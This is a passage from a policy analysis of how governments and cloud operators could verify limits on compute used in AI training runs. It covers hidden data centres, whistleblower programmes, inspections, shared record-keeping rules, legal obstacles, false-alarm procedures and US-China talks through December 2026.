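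Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though it describes the upper end of that range as difficult to hide. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the utility's records.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using infrared images, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. The paper acknowledges that an operator could hide the heat by building underground or releasing it into a large body of water. Ground sensors that pick up vibrations could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are no use for a wide search.

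Satellites can observe another country without its permission, whereas aircraft need access to its airspace and getting electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. None of these sources shows what a data centre is computing, so a suspicious building is a reason to look further, for example at customs records. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared sites need.

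### Challenge inspections and insiders

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that the verifier suspects. Inspectors can check whether the site contains AI chips and read their serial numbers, but they first need a reason to go there. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites of one operation together, because some training methods allow a run to continue after it loses a site.

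Insiders can provide that reason, and may also know what the chips are for. Wasil and colleagues recommend financial rewards, anonymous reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, reports from three people that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards.

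If each person who knows about a hidden cluster has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63% for 100 people and over 99% for 500. The true chance could be much lower, since an employer may choose loyal staff or threaten all of them with the same punishment.

Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews with staff, because an employer might block other ways of contacting the verifier. If inspectors routinely interview many employees, meeting them does not identify anyone as an informer. On a rented cluster, inspectors should interview staff from both the operator and the developer, because the operator's technicians may know where the chips are but not what they are running, while the developer's engineers may know about the training run but not the sites.

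The US Senate passed a bill in 2026 to reward people who report illegal chip exports. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, these people could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and a credible report would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The bill then went to the House of Representatives. Rahman would like a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. He expects such programmes to work well against companies but poorly against states, whose employees are harder to reach from abroad.

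### Many small sites

Rahman concludes from a simulation that many small, unregistered sites could together exceed every present compute threshold by using low-communication training.

He favours three main remedies:

- **Chip tracking.** Training across many small sites is less efficient and therefore needs more chips, which would be difficult to obtain if a register covered most of the supply.
- **A threshold for memory.** Existing and proposed rules define a large cluster by its speed. Rahman would also count memory, because it limits the size of the model that a site can train. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an unregistered run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require about five times as many sites for the same quality of model.
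- **Whistleblowing.** More sites need more people to install and maintain them, and any of those people could report the operation.

He advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone else and do little to stop a determined state.

Rahman considers his general conclusion robust but sees substantial uncertainty in his exact figures for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. His efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, and he extrapolates from these to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, can keep the operation going for up to two years, and loses no time to slow or broken machines.

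Cost is a stronger deterrent to unregistered training runs at California's threshold (10²⁶ FLOP) than at the EU's (10²⁵ FLOP). Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run at the EU's threshold, roughly three times the cost of doing it at one site, and $3.8 billion at California's. He also estimates that the larger run would produce a model no better than one trained efficiently at one site with about a fifth of the compute. Few developers would choose to train this way today, though some might if regulation blocked the cheaper option of using one site. A private company would also struggle to hide purchases worth billions of dollars from financial investigators.

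## What the operators and governments have to agree on

Most of the methods described so far produce evidence about one cluster at a time. To judge a run that used several clusters, a verifier needs compatible records from each cluster and a way to resolve discrepancies between them. No operator can arrange this alone. The table lists what the operators in the three-cluster example would have to agree on.

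### Decisions for all three operators

| Question | What could go wrong without an agreement | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations count? | One operator reports useful operations, another reports all of them | Report every operation, with its number format, and list deductions separately |
| How do operators date and keep records? | A deletes its records before anyone examines C's | Use one time source and a fixed retention period longer than any likely run |
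| Who reports the total? | A regulator counts the run twice, or nobody adds it up | Operators report their own chips to one body, which adds them up |
| Who may order a challenge inspection? | Competitors or governments use inspections to harass rivals | The verifier may, on stated evidence and within a yearly limit |
| Who pays? | Careful operators become more expensive than careless ones | Charge the same fee on every chip-hour |
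| What happens when software changes? | Old reruns and power calibrations no longer match | Give notice, save the old version and run a known test job before and after |
| What happens if a site refuses access? | The total for the whole run becomes uncertain | Count the site at its ceiling until it admits inspectors |

The rule on software needs an exception for urgent security updates, which an operator could install at once and report within a day. The test job matters more than the notice because, without the test job, the verifier could not tell whether a 5% rise in cluster C's power use after an update came from the update or from a hidden job.

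Counting an uncooperative site at its ceiling would give the operator and the developer a reason to open it to the verifier. Cluster C would count as 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10²⁵, which would raise the run's total from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The rule works only if the verifier already knows how many chips the site has and how long they ran.

Operators also have to agree on a unit for splitting the fee. Reruns and checkpoint storage for the example would cost about $10 million. Cluster C would pay $1.4 million of this if operators split the cost in proportion to chip-hours, but $2.5 million if they split it in proportion to compute, because its chips are twice as fast.

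### The site with the worst records

Suppose compute meters measure the work done on clusters A and B exactly, while C's operator reports only its number of chips and hours. C could have contributed anything from zero to the most those chips could do in that time, so the run used between 8.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier cannot tell whether the run crossed California's threshold, even though C did only a quarter of the work.

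If C's operator also reports a utilisation figure accurate to within 25%, the range narrows to 1.03 × 10²⁶ to 1.17 × 10²⁶, entirely above the threshold. A rough figure from C is therefore more useful than more precise figures from A and B.

Cluster C's operator may have little reason to provide detailed logs. If operators passed the cost of reruns and storage on to their customers, the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour would rise to about $2.14. A developer could save about $6 million by moving cluster A's share of the work to a competitor that kept no such records. Detailed logs also record the operator's own mistakes, which it may then have to explain. Lower penalties for faults that operators report themselves would make this less of a deterrent.

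Access to chips is a stronger incentive. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42, which had US approval to buy powerful Nvidia chips, announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for American chips in its data centres. A US official told a congressional committee that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, and would give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters in the UAE (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

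That description of the plan is generous, and the official who gave it was defending chip sales to the UAE. The framework is voluntary and covers one company, so it does not show how to combine records from several companies. But it suggests that an operator will offer to be checked when its chip supply may depend on it.

### Ways to bind the operators

Contracts would be the quickest remedy, because the developer deals with all three operators and could include the same clauses on records and inspections in each rental agreement. But the developer is also the party under suspicion and might quietly waive the clauses later, so the contracts should let the verifier enforce them directly.

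An industry standard could set formats and units without anyone revealing a customer's data. But competitors struggle to reach agreements even on smaller matters. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

A common auditor could examine all three sets of records and release only the total. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). If each company chose its own auditor, no auditor would see the whole of a run split between companies. The accord is also voluntary. Lee and Hedlin point out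 in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it does not require companies to report problems to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

An auditor paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient, so the fee on chip-hours should pay for the audit instead. Inspectors could also work on site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If one agency had inspectors at all three clusters, they could compare what they saw each day.

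National law can override a confidentiality clause and compel an unwilling operator to comply, but existing powers are uneven. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators ongoing access during training.

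According to Lee and Hedlin, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the proposed FRONTIER Act, which Lee and Hedlin describe as stalled, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement would produce the records of chips and hours that a verifier needs to calculate the total compute used in a run.

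If the clusters are in rival countries, only an agreement between the governments can oblige either country to admit the other's inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Treaties take years, so contracts and standards are worth having first. Operators would also learn from using them which record formats work, before governments write any formats into law.

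### Legal limits on sharing

Rental contracts commonly forbid an operator to disclose information about a customer's business, but the customer can consent in advance or a law can create an exception. Trade secrets need more care because EU and US law protects them only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Showing them to an inspector who must keep them confidential does not normally end that protection, but a leak could.

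The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps states' declarations confidential for similar reasons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers might be more willing to submit hardware inventories if those were kept confidential too. Scher describes another option for code, which is to have an AI program review it and report only findings relevant to compliance. The verifier would have to be sure that the right review took place every time and that nobody could fool the program.

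Competition law limits what the operators may tell one another. A cloud company that knows its rivals' spare capacity can judge how much it can charge, and an exchange of such information can be illegal even if nobody agrees on prices. Reporting to an independent body avoids most of the problem, but publishing the totals could still reveal an operator's figures. If a run used only two clusters, each operator could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

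American competition agencies used to tolerate some exchanges of data between competitors, under guidance written for health care but widely followed in other industries. An outside party had to collect the data, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any statistic. Figures for the three-cluster run would not have qualified, because it has only three operators and A did more than half of the work. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so operators would probably want an explicit exemption from competition law.

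Rules on moving data between countries can also create conflicting legal duties. EU law restricts transfers of personal data, which training text and users' conversations often contain. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If cluster C were in China, a California regulator could demand records that C's operator was not allowed to release. The local reruns suggested earlier would reduce the conflict, but China might still have to approve sending the verdict abroad.

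Military sites are the hardest case. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and states would probably insist on a similar exemption in a treaty. But one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, according to an article on War on the Rocks, a defence and security website. If a treaty exempted every such cluster, a developer could move part of a run to one of them.

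*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Where they share a site, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. It lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. Logging off the computers would prevent inspectors from checking how they are used, so an AI agreement would need other compromises, such as counting the chips without examining what they are used for. The agreement would also need to cap the number of exempt chips well below the roughly 7,900 that could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year.

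### Telling a fault from a violation

Suppose cluster C's meters record 10% more energy in one week than its declared work should have used. The cause could be a failing pump, a firmware update that changed the chips' power use, another customer's job missing from the log, or hidden work by the developer. The operator has the maintenance records and the developer has the training transcript, so neither can explain the mismatch alone.

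Honest runs will produce some mismatches. If the verifier makes three comparisons a day at whichever cluster is working, it makes 435 over the 145 days. If 1% of comparisons in an honest run show a mismatch, the run will cause about four false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99%.

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, which the parties can design around the number of false accusations they are willing to accept. The table assumes that an explanation and an inspection each clear 95% of the false alarms that reach them.

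| Step | Who acts | Time limit | False alarms left per honest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison | The verifier | One day | 4.4 |
| Explanation, checked against other evidence | The operator and the developer, separately | One week | 0.22 |
| Inspection, or rerun of the disputed period | Inspectors | One month | 0.011 |
| Formal finding | A panel that all parties appointed beforehand | Two weeks | |

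About one honest run in 90 would then reach the panel. Each added step protects honest operators, but it can also clear a guilty one by mistake. If the explanation and the inspection each do so one time in ten, 19% of the violations that caused an alarm will be cleared.

Training also continues while the procedure runs. An alarm on cluster C's first day might not reach the panel until about day 38 of 40. The developer should therefore have to preserve all its records from the first alarm, and the parties should agree beforehand on when the verifier may pause a run. The War on the Rocks article likewise proposes that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are.

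The verifier may find that something is wrong without learning who did it. If operator A's record of a checkpoint differs from operator B's, each can blame the other. Separate questioning and signed receipts help but won't resolve every case. The agreement therefore needs to say who is accountable when the verifier can't tell who is at fault. The developer could be accountable for the run's total compute, since only the developer dealt with every operator, and each operator for its own records. Between states, each government would be accountable for the operators on its territory.

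A default of this kind could lead to the wrong party being blamed. An operator could falsify its own records to harm a customer that competes with it, so the panel should not find against anyone on one party's records alone. The panel should also compare cases over time, because accidental faults ought to occur on all kinds of jobs. If a site's mismatches always occur on one customer's jobs, the panel should investigate further.

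### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, which instruments could not always do, but inspectors could also spy. According to the War on the Rocks article, neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

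The chance of finding a test by inspection depended heavily on other evidence. If 40 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and one was a test, three random inspections would find it 7.5% of the time and seven would find it 17.5% of the time. By the earlier rule for deterrence (p × L > G), the penalty would have to be more than about 13 times the gain from cheating with three inspections, or about 6 times with seven. If intelligence reduced the list to ten tremors, the chances of finding the test would rise to 30% and 70%. An AI agreement with a yearly quota of challenge inspections would also depend on registers, meters and informants to narrow the list of sites.

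Inspections of AI clusters could reveal more than inspections of test sites. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side stored the reports and analysed them years later with better AI. The War on the Rocks article therefore warns that progress in AI improves both detection and spying. It proposes verification channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It describes the feasibility of such channels against a hostile state as "conjecture".

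Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, although they start from pessimistic assumptions. They assume that training across many small data centres loses little efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They conclude that rules for AI work in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Their main scheme combines simple verification devices in each data centre with a facility that both sides have checked, where sensitive computations can run confidentially.

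Neither position is based on a test of a complete system, and the two are partly compatible. A guarded facility that releases only a pass or a fail would keep most secrets inside. The timing of its messages could still reveal when a laboratory was busy, but the facility could prevent that by sending a message of the same length every week, whether or not a run was under way. The political problem is harder, because a government that expects a decisive lead from secret training has no reason to accept even a perfect system.

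Governments could also start with a weaker agreement. The War on the Rocks article considers one that requires states to declare large training runs and allow monitoring of them, without limiting their size. Measurement errors would matter less than under a cap, because a developer near the threshold could declare the run. If runs were capped at 10²⁶ operations, a 30% error in the example would start a dispute about whether the run was legal.

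### Limits on the verifier's power

A body that received reports on every large job would learn companies' plans. A government could use that knowledge to favour some firms and obstruct others, and a thief could sell it.

The verifying body's powers might also grow. Scher's list of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, polygraphs and sting operations, though he acknowledges that some of the mechanisms he lists may prove undesirable. Counting chips and computing operations requires none of these three methods, and a law on compute could explicitly exclude them.

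Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Fixed compliance costs could also concentrate power, even without misuse. A cost of $1 million a year per operator would be about 6% of revenue for a firm that rented out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, but 0.2% for one with 30,000. Exempting small operators would solve this but make it easier to split a run into small parts. A short standard report for small operators, paid for by the regulator, seems a better compromise.

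Several safeguards could limit abuse:

- **Independent approval.** Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches. This would guard against both lenient domestic authorities and overreach by foreign ones.
- **A way to stop abusive challenges.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours.
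- **A record of the verifier's own searches.** The verifier could keep these in a chained log like the operators', so that a court could later see whose records it had examined and why.
- **Divided access.** Operators could encrypt the sensitive parts of their reports so that two separate institutions had to cooperate to read them.

The convention also lets member states demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever done so. Governments that relied on challenge inspections in an AI agreement would therefore have little experience to draw on, and they might hesitate to request the first one.

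### Talks and proposals up to December 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI safety but have not agreed to verify compute. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

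The planned US-China AI incident channel needs some of the same groundwork as compute verification, though it would not measure compute. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how it protects sensitive information. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and a joint review after each incident. The same subgroups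 could later work on formats for compute records.

It is uncertain whether the talks have continued. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round would take place on 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It also quoted the Chinese AI expert Gong Ke, who urged the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which to report.

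The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they examined, so this promise is a poor test of whether the two countries could verify limits on data centres.

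Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Enforcing the rule will require overseas operators to know who their customers are, which would also help a verifier. But China may now be more suspicious of any American request for customer records.

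Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). It examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and groups the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything, and it acknowledges that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

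Some preparation can be done without a treaty. Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. She considers mandatory hardware inventories unlikely for now, because no central body has the power to demand them. Voluntary reports by developers are more feasible, and a public database of company announcements, patents and chip shipments is more feasible still, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA compares public information about nuclear activities with states' own reports and its inspectors' findings.

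Government support for anything binding is weak. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.
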